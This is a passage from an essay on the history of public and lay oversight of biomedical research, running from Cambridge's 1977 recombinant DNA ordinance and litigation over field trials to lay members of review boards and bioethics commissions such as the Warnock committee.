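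He appointed nine residents instead. They included a nun from a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee and an infectious disease doctor. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky, worked on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University and, according to Scheffler, was aligned with Science for the People. The city's health commissioner was to chair the board but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, became chair.

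The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It could ask for laboratory plans and hire consultants, and its members cross-examined experts from both sides. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in Science for the People's magazine, reports that the witnesses ranged from NIH dignitaries to laboratory technicians.

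The board decided that the scientists had to prove the research safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could have met this standard if it were taken literally. The chairman of Harvard's research committee had said that no one knew the consequences of the experiments because no one had done them. Krimsky wrote afterwards that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogy and evolutionary theory and had little data behind them. In practice, the board treated the remaining doubts as reasons for extra precautions and did not recommend a ban.

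In January 1977 the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with additions. The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on the researchers it funded. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) put the board's recommendations into law for everyone in the city. Violators could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

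The ordinance banned P4 experiments, which the NIH allowed. It also required every P3 experiment to use bacteria that met the EK2 standard, meaning they were too weak to have much chance of surviving outside the laboratory. Universities had to train all their laboratory staff, test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect any living in workers' intestines. The NIH already required each institution to have a biohazards committee. Cambridge added technicians and at least one resident from outside the institution to each committee, and set up a city committee to oversee them.

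Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, in the Crimson, reported that two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research both praised the board. George Wald, a Nobel laureate, opposed the work. Matthew Meselson supported it and had one reservation, about EK2. He thought a P3 laboratory combined with weakened bacteria was safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes, a former mayor, replied that the board expected some P4 experiments to move down to P3, and that the extra precaution would cause researchers little trouble. This was a good technical answer, and the NIH did soon relax its rules.

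On 7 February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and then passed the ordinance 9–0. Ackermann, who had steered the ordinance through, told Dalton that the city could not stop the work anyway, because scientists would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb (*City Council Approves DNA Research*).

The board wrote in its report that genetic research raised "profound philosophical issues" that were outside its charge. The city's authority came from public health law, so the board could ask whether the work would make people ill but not whether it was worth doing. Park and Thacher regretted that the board had not examined who would profit from genetic engineering or the ecological dangers. The board was far more representative than the Asilomar conference, but it considered much the same kind of risk.

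*Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber 2025) argues that activists and historians, including Krimsky, have made the Cambridge episode into a myth. The ordinance mostly followed the NIH guidelines. *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory* (Chira 1978) reported that city inspectors toured Harvard's finished $600,000 building in October 1978. Harvard never used the new laboratory for P3 experiments, because the NIH had loosened its rules by the time it was ready. Leber is right that the technical changes were modest, but the dissenters had more influence in Cambridge than at Asilomar. The critics testified, a public body assessed their arguments in a written report, and the council changed the law.

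### Did local control drive research away?

Some research moved elsewhere. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or at Cold Spring Harbor, and Gilbert took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare research centre. David Baltimore, the virologist who had opened the Asilomar conference, complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade experiments he wanted to do, though they were "legal by NIH" standards. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions and accepted that researchers felt handicapped, but he was not very sympathetic. He wrote that if no organism was safe enough for an experiment, that was "a motivation to create them".

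A Harvard dean said in January 1977 that the university's laboratory would not be ready until May or June anyway, so the city was not responsible for all of the delay.

Companies could leave more easily than universities, so their choices are a better test. Biogen, which grew out of a meeting of scientists in Geneva in 1978, had spread its laboratories over several countries so that no one government could hold it up. When it looked for an American site in 1980, one of its investors warned it about the Cambridge biohazards committee. The company told the city that Cambridge was "only a preference", but its internal documents, which Scheffler quotes, call being close to MIT or Harvard "of key importance". According to the documents, Biogen preferred Cambridge to the surrounding towns because "the battle […] has been fought" there.

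The council had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules a year after passing them, and Biogen helped revive them. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council recalled the review board in November 1980 to study commercial manufacturing. Academic laboratories generally grew bacteria in volumes under ten litres, and even a pilot factory would need at least ten times as much. A former board member said that she and her neighbours in East Cambridge were "very, very frightened". The board learned that many nearby buildings had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which leaked into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it left the site.

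Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and objected only to an annual review of its permit, because the city could then have shut down a plant on which the company had spent millions. The council settled for an annual inspection and passed the new ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci voting against. In June 1982, despite the new rules, a Biogen technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from the drains.

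The Genetics Institute had a harder time in Somerville, which borders Cambridge and had no rules on recombinant DNA. The company's founder, Mark Ptashne, had led Harvard's effort to build the P3 laboratory. The company told Somerville that "left wing radicals" and politicians who wanted headlines had created the early fears. Ptashne offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan in early 1981, and an alderman asked how the scientists thought people in Somerville felt, if the work had frightened scientists five years earlier. The aldermen would not issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a ban, so the company gave up on the site.

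The company then opened in Boston, after a similar dispute with residents of Mission Hill, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Its chief executive recalled that Vellucci told him privately before the vote, "I'm going to roast you [...] but don't worry I want you here." The mayor had come to value the jobs and tax revenue.

By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules on recombinant DNA, many of which the industry had promoted. In the early 1990s its trade association, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, began offering towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. Banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had the city's approval. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there.

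This history is good evidence that lay control does not always drive research away. It is much weaker evidence that regulation created Boston's biotechnology industry, although people who were there say it did. David Clem, a councillor in 1976 who later became a developer of laboratory buildings, told GBH News that Cambridge became "the go-to place, because the rules were established". But Biogen's advisers stressed the universities. Cambridge also had acres of empty land, cleared for a NASA centre that was never built, and a 1980 state law limiting property taxes gave it a strong reason to attract businesses. The San Francisco Bay Area also developed a large industry, and companies there looked for towns with lenient rules. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid the protesters in Berkeley.

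Somerville's residents, however, did drive a company away. Ptashne's firm wanted to know in advance what a city would require, and Somerville could not tell it. Citizens had earlier questioned scientists for 75 hours, but by the 1990s the industry was recommending a model ordinance that left approval to a town's board of health and avoided public hearings. Even so, in a 1990 survey two-thirds of companies worried that local regulation would be an obstacle. Companies had learned to like predictable rules, and they might have liked them just as well if experts had written them.

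### Suing under environmental law

Massachusetts courts gave towns great freedom to stop research without answering the researchers. In the mid-1980s Arthur D. Little, a Cambridge consulting firm, challenged a city ban on toxic chemicals the firm was studying for the Defense Department. The state's highest court upheld the ban and said that health authorities did not have to give reasons for such a regulation.

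The National Environmental Policy Act, passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they fund or approve. If the effects could be significant, the agency must publish a full environmental impact statement. If it expects them to be minor, it can write a shorter assessment explaining why. The Act does not forbid harmful projects. A judge can ask only whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, and can halt the project until it has.

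A plaintiff also needs legal standing. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) the Supreme Court held that an organisation could not sue merely because it had a long-standing interest in a problem and was well qualified to judge it. It had to show that the project it opposed would harm its own members. Under this rule, a critic can have standing because they live near a laboratory, but not because of their expertise alone.

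In 1977 Ferdinand Mack, a resident of Frederick, Maryland, sued to stop an NIH experiment at the Army's old biological weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick, in the same city. The researchers planned to put DNA from a mouse virus into weakened *E. coli* and expose mice to the bacteria, to find out whether such organisms were dangerous, as Mack feared. In *Mack v. Califano* (1978) a federal judge refused to stop the experiment. The judge found that the NIH had considered the risks carefully enough, since it had published an impact statement on its guidelines and was going to do the work in a P4 laboratory.

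Jeremy Rifkin, a political campaigner who had studied economics, had more success. He began his career as a critic of biotechnology in 1977 by interrupting a National Academy of Sciences meeting until the organisers let him speak, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*. In 1983 his Foundation on Economic Trends and several allies sued the NIH over a field trial.

Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, had removed the gene that lets a common bacterium help ice form on leaves. They wanted to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on potato plants in northern California. If these crowded out the ordinary bacteria, the crop might survive a light frost. The NIH's advisory committee first supported the trial by only 7 votes to 5. The NIH's director asked for another review, the researchers revised their plan, and the committee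 approved it 19–0. The director gave permission in June 1983.

To get a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops an activity until a full trial, Rifkin had to persuade a judge that the NIH had probably broken the Act and that going ahead could do irreversible harm. He did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. The judge also had to weigh how delay would harm the researchers and the public. In May 1984 Judge John Sirica halted the Berkeley field test and barred the NIH from approving any other releases by institutions it funded. In February 1985 an appeals court lifted the wider ban but kept the order against the field test.

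The central issue in the appeals court's opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* was whether the bacteria might spread. The NIH had treated this as a major worry about releasing engineered organisms, yet its record of the decision contained little more than a remark that few live cells would travel by air or on insects, and that those few would struggle to survive. The court said that the agency had to examine the question properly and show its reasoning, but did not say that the remark was wrong.

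Many scientists thought the lawsuit was an abuse. Bacteria without the ice gene already existed in nature, and a committee that included the relevant specialists had considered the plan twice. Rifkin objected to genetic engineering itself, but in court he could argue that the paperwork was inadequate and win months of delay without anyone finding a hazard. Opponents can keep using this tactic because some risks of a release can't be measured until it happens. One of the appeals judges, George MacKinnon, agreed that the NIH's review was inadequate but warned in a separate opinion that it would be a "national catastrophe" if litigants' delays crippled the new science.

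The researchers planted their treated potatoes in April 1987, nearly four years after the NIH had approved the trial, and monitoring found no harm. The lawsuit caused only part of the delay. The Environmental Protection Agency had also taken over the review of such tests, and people living near proposed sites had begun to object. In 1986 the supervisors of Monterey County, California, used their own powers to block a company's trial of similar bacteria.

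The complaint of abuse has some force against the length of the delay, but less against the ruling. The committee's 19–0 vote showed that its members agreed and gave outsiders no way to check why. Rifkin won a right to an answer, but the Act gave him no further power over the decision once the NIH had written an adequate assessment. The courts also became less welcoming. In 1991, in another of his foundation's cases, the same appeals court doubted that a group had legal standing just because an agency had failed to produce information the group wanted.

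Demands for a better assessment are sometimes scientifically justified as well. Residents of Boston spent years fighting a P4-type laboratory that Boston University had planned since 2003, and the state's highest court ruled that it could not open without further safety studies, as The Scientist's *NIH to re-review Boston biolab* recounts. In 2007 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the NIH's safety assessment of the building. It found that the NIH had not thoroughly worked out the worst cases or adequately compared the risks at other sites, as Grens reports in *NIH botched biolab safety study*.

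## Seats for non-scientists on research review committees

City councillors and judges could stop a recombinant DNA experiment, but committees made the routine decisions about which experiments were safe. From the late 1970s, federal rules reserved some committee seats for lay members, people who are not scientists in the field or do not work for the institution under review. Lay members hear the whole discussion and can vote, so in principle the seat gives them access, an answer and a share of power.

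### The NIH committee after 1978

The NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974 with 14 members, all scientists. In 1976 the committee asked for two lay members and got a professor of government and a bioethicist, according to Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Fredrickson, the NIH's director, wanted a wider discussion. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls telling the committee's chairman by telephone that there would be a public hearing on its draft rules, which left the chairman visibly dejected when he went back to his colleagues.

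Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, whose department included the NIH, made the larger change at the end of 1978. He expanded the committee to 25 voting members and took over the power to appoint them. At least six had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a 1982 briefing for Congress, Johnson counts six non-biologists among the 14 people who joined on 29 December. That gave non-biologists about a quarter of the seats, or nearly a third if the two earlier lay members stayed on. The share was higher by the mid-1990s, when the committee had 14 scientists and nine public representatives, according to Brown's *Zooming Through Review*.

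Several scientists protested, including Paul Berg, who had organised the Asilomar conference. They feared that laymen would not understand the science, as the National Library of Medicine recounts. They had some reason to worry, because the NIH normally kept technical review separate from policy review, and the new committee combined the two. A lawyer could now vote on how much containment a virus needed. Collins and Evans later argued against this kind of mixing.

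The rules loosened quickly after the new members joined. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. Many researchers now had to notify only a local committee. In 1981 the national committee voted to exempt work with the strain altogether. The lay members probably did little to cause this, since specialists had already agreed in 1977 that K-12 was harmless, and the 1978 guidelines had added a procedure for revising them. But the lay members did not prevent it either, as they might have done out of caution if they had been unable to follow the science.

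In April 1981 the committee discussed a proposal by David Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. After months of redrafting, the committee voted 17–3 in February 1982 for an alternative by Susan Gottesman, which kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Scientists held most of the seats, so the lay members could not have produced this result alone. Even if all three opponents were scientists, most of the scientists who voted must have supported Gottesman, who was a molecular biologist herself. In June the committee considered whether to forbid the use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons, a subject that Baltimore had kept off the agenda at Asilomar, but decided that the existing treaty was enough.

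The new procedure for revising the guidelines may have helped outside critics more than the seats did, because critics could use it without waiting for a Secretary to appoint them. Anyone could propose a change. The NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, the committee discussed it in public along with any comments, and an official then published a final decision.

Fredrickson wrote that after the committee was expanded, even the "most fervent dissident" could no longer complain that the NIH had failed to consult the public. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, writes in his foreword to a later memoir by Fredrickson that people came to see the expanded committee as broadly representative of public opinion. Both men had helped to run the system, so their approval is weak evidence that the public agreed.

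### Local committees and ethics boards

The 1978 guidelines also required the biosafety committee that oversees the work at each university or institute to include at least two members from outside the institution, to represent the surrounding community's interests in health and the environment. As the NIH loosened its own controls, more decisions fell to these local committees. In 1981 a working group suggested dropping the detailed rules on their membership, but the requirement for two outside members remained. An outside member can still be a scientist, such as a biologist from another university in the same city.

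Ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards, must approve research on people before it begins. Their membership rules grew out of a national commission's work in the 1970s and are in section 46.107 of the federal regulations on human research. Each board must have at least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific and at least one who has no other connection with the institution and no immediate family member there. Klitzman (2012), in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, objects that an NIH office allowed one person to fill both seats. Boards need only five members, so one may consist of a single outsider and four of the institution's own scientists.

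An ethics board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and its nonscientist has one vote like everyone else. Under the regulations, a full meeting cannot approve research unless a nonscientist is present, but the other members can outvote that person.

### Why universities had to comply and companies did not

Although the NIH's guidelines were not law, an institution that wanted NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them, including the rules on committee membership, or risk losing the money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, using recombinant DNA. An NIH inquiry found that he had broken both the guidelines and the rules on human research, and the agency penalised his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones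 for three years.

The threat of losing federal money did not affect companies that took none. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached the floor of either house. In 1980 the NIH added a voluntary compliance scheme, and by 1983, according to Talbot, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees. Companies had a reason to join because they could get official approval to make products such as insulin in large volumes. But they also wanted to protect their trade secrets, so committee members had to decide whether to close parts of their meetings to the public. Only a few places, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules binding on every laboratory.

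The gap is narrower for research on people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires an ethics board with the same two kinds of member for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A company that funds its own research on people generally does not need a board unless it is testing a product the FDA regulates.

### What lay members do in meetings

For *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members* (2003), Sengupta and Lo contacted 20 ethics boards at leading American medical centres in 2000. Eleven agreed to take part, and 32 of their lay members gave telephone interviews. Of these members, 94% said their main contribution was simplifying consent forms, which explain a study to people who might join it. The same proportion had had positive experiences with the scientists, but 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by them. Some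 78% wanted more intensive training for future members.

A newsletter article, *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* (2003), adds details from an interview with Sengupta. Only seven of the 32 had received any formal orientation, which could be as little as an hour's conversation. One man who happened to know about a drug under review asked whether two bad reactions might have occurred because patients hadn't followed instructions. He said his colleagues looked at him "like you just landed from Krypton" and went on talking. He had relevant knowledge, so they seem to have been reacting to his position on the board.

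The 32 members interviewed were not typical of the public. Twenty-three had graduate or professional degrees, including three lawyers and a dentist, and on average the 32 had served for more than eight years. Klitzman suspects that people who feel unprepared or overwhelmed leave much sooner. If he is right, interviews with long-serving members underestimate the problem.

Klitzman interviewed 46people from 34 institutions between 2007 and 2009, nearly all chairs, administrators and regular members. They disagreed about whom the lay member was supposed to represent. One board had used a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired research director, and its spokesman valued them but did not think of them as representing the community. Another board had trusted an American Indian member to speak for a culture the member turned out not to know well. Ministers on a third board had told their congregations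 about the hospital's good work on diabetes and helped it recruit subjects. Klitzman points out that this could create a conflict of interest, since the regulations put these people on the board to protect subjects.

People in interviews report only what they remember and are willing to admit. For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 meetings and also interviewed members. Boards usually assign each application to one or more reviewers, who lead the discussion. Members from outside the institution were rarely the main reviewer and were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewer, they took less part than other members in the same position. When they had no assigned role, they contributed much more, and they talked more than the others about what the consent form told people. They brought a nonscientist's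 view of the study but did not seem to represent the community.

This suggests that some of the deference comes from how boards divide the work. Someone who has to summarise a drug trial for a room of doctors is likely to notice mainly what they don't know, but the same person can listen to a doctor's summary and ask what a patient would think of it.

Nonscientists' experience also differs between institutions. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* surveyed 28 nonscientists and 135 scientists on the agency's own ethics boards. Nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists who answered thought their primary duty was reviewing the consent document. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* contrasts these nonscientists, who said they contributed to decisions and were listened to, with lay members at academic medical centres.

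*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025), the widest survey of the evidence, found 38 relevant studies from around the world. Several reported that scientists and doctors dominated the discussion and that lay members relied on them for everything except the consent form. One study compared nonscientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, separate panels that advise researchers on local concerns. The nonscientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their communities. The regulations may encourage this difference, because they define a lay member as someone who lacks either a scientific outlook or a job at the institution.

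### Are the seats token?

Critics who call these seats token have good evidence when they point to the members' training, the respect they get and their part in the scientific side of a review. Members who rely on colleagues to explain what they are voting on gain little from having a vote. Some of the members Sengupta interviewed thought the scientists tolerated them only because federal rules required their presence.

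Berg's objection is mostly wrong about consent forms, because a lack of medical training is useful in judging whether they are clear. One chair told Klitzman that his board gives extra weight to its lay members' opinion on whether to postpone a study, and that it will postpone one if the form is unclear. He said doctors need the help because they know what all the words mean and cannot easily imagine reading the form with a sixth-grade education.

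The benefit is less certain than lay members themselves suggest. The interview and observation studies did not test whether patients understood the revised forms better, or whether boards with more lay members made different decisions. Lay members also improve the form only after researchers have chosen the question and designed the trial. A member who makes the risks clear helps the study's subjects, but may have no influence on whether the study is worth those risks.

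Lay members could do more if boards trained them properly and appointed several at a time, both of which members asked for in Sengupta and Lo's study. The scientists on these boards can fairly reply that suitable people are hard to find and keep. One institution with 220 board members employed somebody full-time to recruit and train them, which a small college could not afford.

### Gene therapy and the end of the national committee

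Non-scientists had their clearest influence on the NIH's national committee after most laboratory work no longer needed its attention. In the mid-1980s the committee began reviewing gene therapy, which puts new genes into patients. Walters, an ethicist, chaired the working group that did the first round of reviews. In 1985 the group finished *Points to Consider*, a list of matters that researchers had to address in their proposals. Lay members of ethics boards seldom help set the questions that researchers must answer.

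Before the committee first approved a human gene transfer study, in 1988, a minority of members held out and got more safety information from the investigators. The study would put marker genes into cancer patients' cells to track those cells. The surgeon Steven Rosenberg, who led the team, recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the committee was split at first, and that the NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, said he wanted unanimity. Rosenberg's team supplied more data, and in December the committee approved the study 13–0 with one abstention. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) notes that the investigators had been reluctant to provide safety information the committee had asked for.

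Jeremy Rifkin, who had delayed the ice-minus field test, then sued over the review process. The NIH settled, and Rosenberg's team treated its first patient in May 1989.

During the 1990s the FDA built up its own expertise in gene therapy, and companies and researchers faced two federal reviews of the same trial. In 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the agency's review committee. The NIH received 71 written comments from respondents including patient groups, industry, ethicists and scientific societies (NIH, 1997). The American Society for Microbiology was among those opposed. Varmus kept the committee but planned to cut it from 25 members to 15 and end its power to approve individual experiments (NIH, 1996). From 1997 only the FDA could approve them. This removed a duplicate review, but the FDA reviews applications in private, while the NIH's committee met in public.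 Lay members could still question researchers publicly but could no longer vote to stop a trial.

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH responded by moving the committee's advisory review ahead of the local boards' decisions. The committee kept this reduced role until August 2018, when NIH (2018) proposed removing all its roles from the guidelines, including its work on biosafety. Nineteen people signed a letter in *Science*, *Protect NIH's DNA advisory committee* (2018). The NIH went ahead in 2019 and replaced the committee with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which included patient advocates and advised the director on new biotechnologies.

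NExTRAC lasted about six years. In May 2025 its members learned by email that the NIH was closing the committee, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. At its last meeting, on 29 September, the committee presented a draft report on involving the public as partners in clinical research, which the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, praised. Other agencies also closed panels that year. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that NASA disbanded more than half of its advisory boards.

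Outside seats on local biosafety committees have outlasted both national committees. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) explains that since June 2025 institutions have had to post the local committees' minutes online, and the NIH has published the members' names. Neighbours of a laboratory can now read what the committee discussed, apart from permitted redactions, and find out who is supposed to represent them.

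In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards. According to NIH's *Request for Comment*, the new policy would reduce paperwork for low-risk research and strengthen the role of the local committees. The agency held six regional listening sessions while preparing the draft and took written comments until 19 October. A separate federal policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous creates a national Independent Third-Party Review Board, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. Like the 1976 guidelines, that policy places its new duties on institutions that receive federal money.

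## How ethicists and patients became recognised voices in medicine

American ethics boards have lay members because federal regulations require them. Two other groups of outsiders gained more influence over medical research. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers turned bioethics into a profession, and governments began appointing them to commissions. AIDS activists, many of whom had HIV, learned enough science to argue with the researchers running drug trials, and protested until the researchers listened.

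### How outsiders reached the bedside

In *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991), the historian David Rothman dates this change in the United States to between 1966 and 1976. Until then doctors had settled most ethical questions in medicine among themselves. Rothman thinks patients accepted this while they knew their doctors, who visited them at home and often belonged to the same community. After the Second World War medicine moved into large hospitals, and doctors became strangers to their patients. Patients then had less reason to object when other strangers, such as judges and philosophers, began checking on the doctors.

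Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, did much to start the process that gave ethicists and patients a voice in medicine. In 1966 he published short descriptions of 22 studies that he considered unethical. In one, researchers injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients without telling them what the cells were. But Beecher did not want outsiders to police research, because he thought a conscientious investigator was a patient's best protection.

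Other doctors were blunter. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on the social effects of medical science. Christiaan Barnard, the South African surgeon who had recently performed the first human heart transplant, told the Senate that such a commission would put American surgeons so far behind him that they would never catch up.

Medicine already had one discouraging example of outsiders with power. In the early 1960s a Seattle dialysis centre had too few machines for everyone dying of kidney failure, so a committee of seven, only one of them a doctor, chose which patients to treat. The members considered income, churchgoing and service to the community, and critics accused them of favouring people like themselves. They had no agreed rules for choosing, and it is hard to see how any rules could have made the choice a good one.

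Mondale's proposal failed, but a scandal revived the idea. In July 1972 newspapers revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in about 400 black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The doctors had deceived the men about their treatment and kept penicillin from them. *National Research Act Protects Human Research Subjects*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, describes how such revelations led to a movement for formal safeguards. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974.

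### A commission that officials had to answer

The U.S. *National Research Act* (1974) created an eleven-member commission to identify the "basic ethical principles" for research on human beings. Exactly five members had to have done such research. The other six could come from fields including law, theology, philosophy and public affairs, although a doctor who had never done research could also take one of these places. The members chose their own chairman.

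The commission could only advise, but Congress gave it a firm right to an answer, which few outside critics have had. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare had to publish each recommendation within 60 days and invite comments. He then had 180 days to decide whether to act on it, and had to publish his reasons if he refused.

The commission briefly had something close to power on one subject, research on living fetuses. The Act stopped the department from funding most of this research until the commission recommended a policy, and gave it four months to do so. In 1975 the commission recommended allowing some of the research under conditions, and the Secretary lifted the ban.

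The commission set out its principles in the Belmont Report of 1978. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who was on its staff, explains that the commission matched each principle to a practical task. Respect for persons requires researchers to get informed consent. Beneficence requires them to weigh risks against benefits, and justice governs how they select subjects. The Tuskegee doctors had violated all three principles by lying to the men, withholding a cure and choosing people who were poor and black.

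In 1979 Beauchamp and the religious ethicist James Childress published a textbook that applied a similar scheme to medicine in general, with four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. This approach became known as principlism, and it gave the new profession a method it could teach.

Congress replaced the national commission with a President's Commission, which operated from January 1980 to March 1983, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016). Under the U.S. Code (2008), it had three researchers, three people from health care and five from fields such as ethics, law and the social sciences. Researchers had fewer seats than before, but together with the health care members they now had a majority.

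### Britain's lay regulator

Britain gave outsiders more power. In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Four years later, the government asked a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to advise on IVF and embryo research. The members included doctors, a biologist, a theologian and a lawyer.

In 1984, the Warnock committee recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Shortly after that point, a line of cells called the primitive streak forms, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed all embryo research, and four others objected to creating embryos for research. The committee printed their dissents in the report.

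Many scientists came to see a regulator as protection against a ban. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won its first main vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, and failed only because Parliament ran out of time. Five years later MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act set up an authority to license it. Montgomery, in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, describes the Act as English law's first attempt at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable.

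The Act's *Schedule 1 The Authority* sets the rules for choosing the authority's members. The chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with embryos outside the body or helped decide to fund such research. People with any of these backgrounds must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) show that this schedule still governs appointments.

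An American commission could recommend limits on research, but the British authority can refuse a laboratory a licence. Its lay members are in the majority and can question the specialists who sit with them, which gives them an advantage over the lone nonscientist on an American ethics board. But the authority represents the public only loosely. A government minister appoints all the members, and the schedule requires only that lay members come from outside the field, with no seats reserved for patients or for people who object to embryo research.

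### What happened to the theologians' questions

The American sociologist John H. Evans (not the Robert Evans who writes with Collins) thinks ethicists gained their place in government by giving up the most important questions. In the early 1960s, scientists expected that they would soon be able to clone people and alter their genes. Theologians argued with them in public about what a human being is and what medicine is for. Evans calls these arguments about ends in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*. In an argument about means, people take the goal for granted and debate whether a technology achieves it.

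Commissions and hospital committees then replaced the public as the main audience. Their members needed rules they could apply to case after case and defend to people of any religion. Evans (2000), in *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism*, traces the appeal of principles to the belief that people far from a case should be able to understand and check the decision. A federal official can check whether a consent form lists a drug's risks, but not whether a board has understood the purpose of medicine.

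The theologian James Gustafson complained about the narrowing in the late 1970s. He compared asking whether to turn off a particular patient's respirator to asking whether a carpenter's helper in Kansas City should earn $8.20 or $8.55 an hour. According to Evans, theologians left because they wanted to debate ends and the committees did not. He says officials did not shut them out for talking about God, since most of them had already switched to secular language.

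Evans's best example is the worry about "playing God". In 1980 the leaders of three national religious organisations, one Protestant, one Catholic and one Jewish, wrote to President Carter about the dangers of genetic engineering. The President's Commission took up the subject and, according to Evans, decided that the worry about playing God was really a worry about safety. The religious leaders had access, but the commission answered a different question from the one they had raised. Wynne had made the same complaint about officials who treat every objection as one about risk.

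Bioethicists have replied to Evans. Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, praises the book in which Evans first made the argument at length, but objects that Evans's definition of a bioethicist excludes anyone who argues about ends, including Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost all bioethicists regard as founders of the field. Wolpe adds that bioethicists discuss ultimate goals endlessly in books, journals and newspapers. He suggests that in a liberal democracy such discussion belongs there, in pulpits and "around watercoolers", and that public commissions should probably avoid it.

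Wolpe is right about the definition, which guarantees that Evans's claim about bioethicists is partly true. But Wolpe largely accepts Evans's claim about commissions and defends what they do. The problem with his defence is that nobody in government has to respond to a sermon, whereas the Secretary had to respond to the national commission. If citizens can discuss the purpose of a technology only where no official has to respond, its developers will usually choose that purpose.

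Some practitioners want the public to do more than discuss a new technology. *Socrates Untenured* (2020), in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT researcher who works on gene drives, wants the public to have a veto over their use. Gene drives spread an engineered gene through a wild population and could wipe out a species. The essay argues that people must rely on scientists to find out whether such a technology is safe, but that experiments cannot settle whether people want to live in a world of redesigned species.

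American commissions that did consider ends ran into trouble. President George W. Bush's bioethics council, under the physician and ethicist Leon Kass, debated human dignity at length and in 2002 split 10–7 over a moratorium on cloning embryos for research. According to a Commonweal review of a later book by Evans, liberals pilloried this council, and conservatives had dismissed two of its predecessors. The Warnock committee was also divided, but its 14-day limit gave Parliament a rule that inspectors could enforce. Commissions can evidently consider ends and still be useful to officials, though they may not persuade the losing side.

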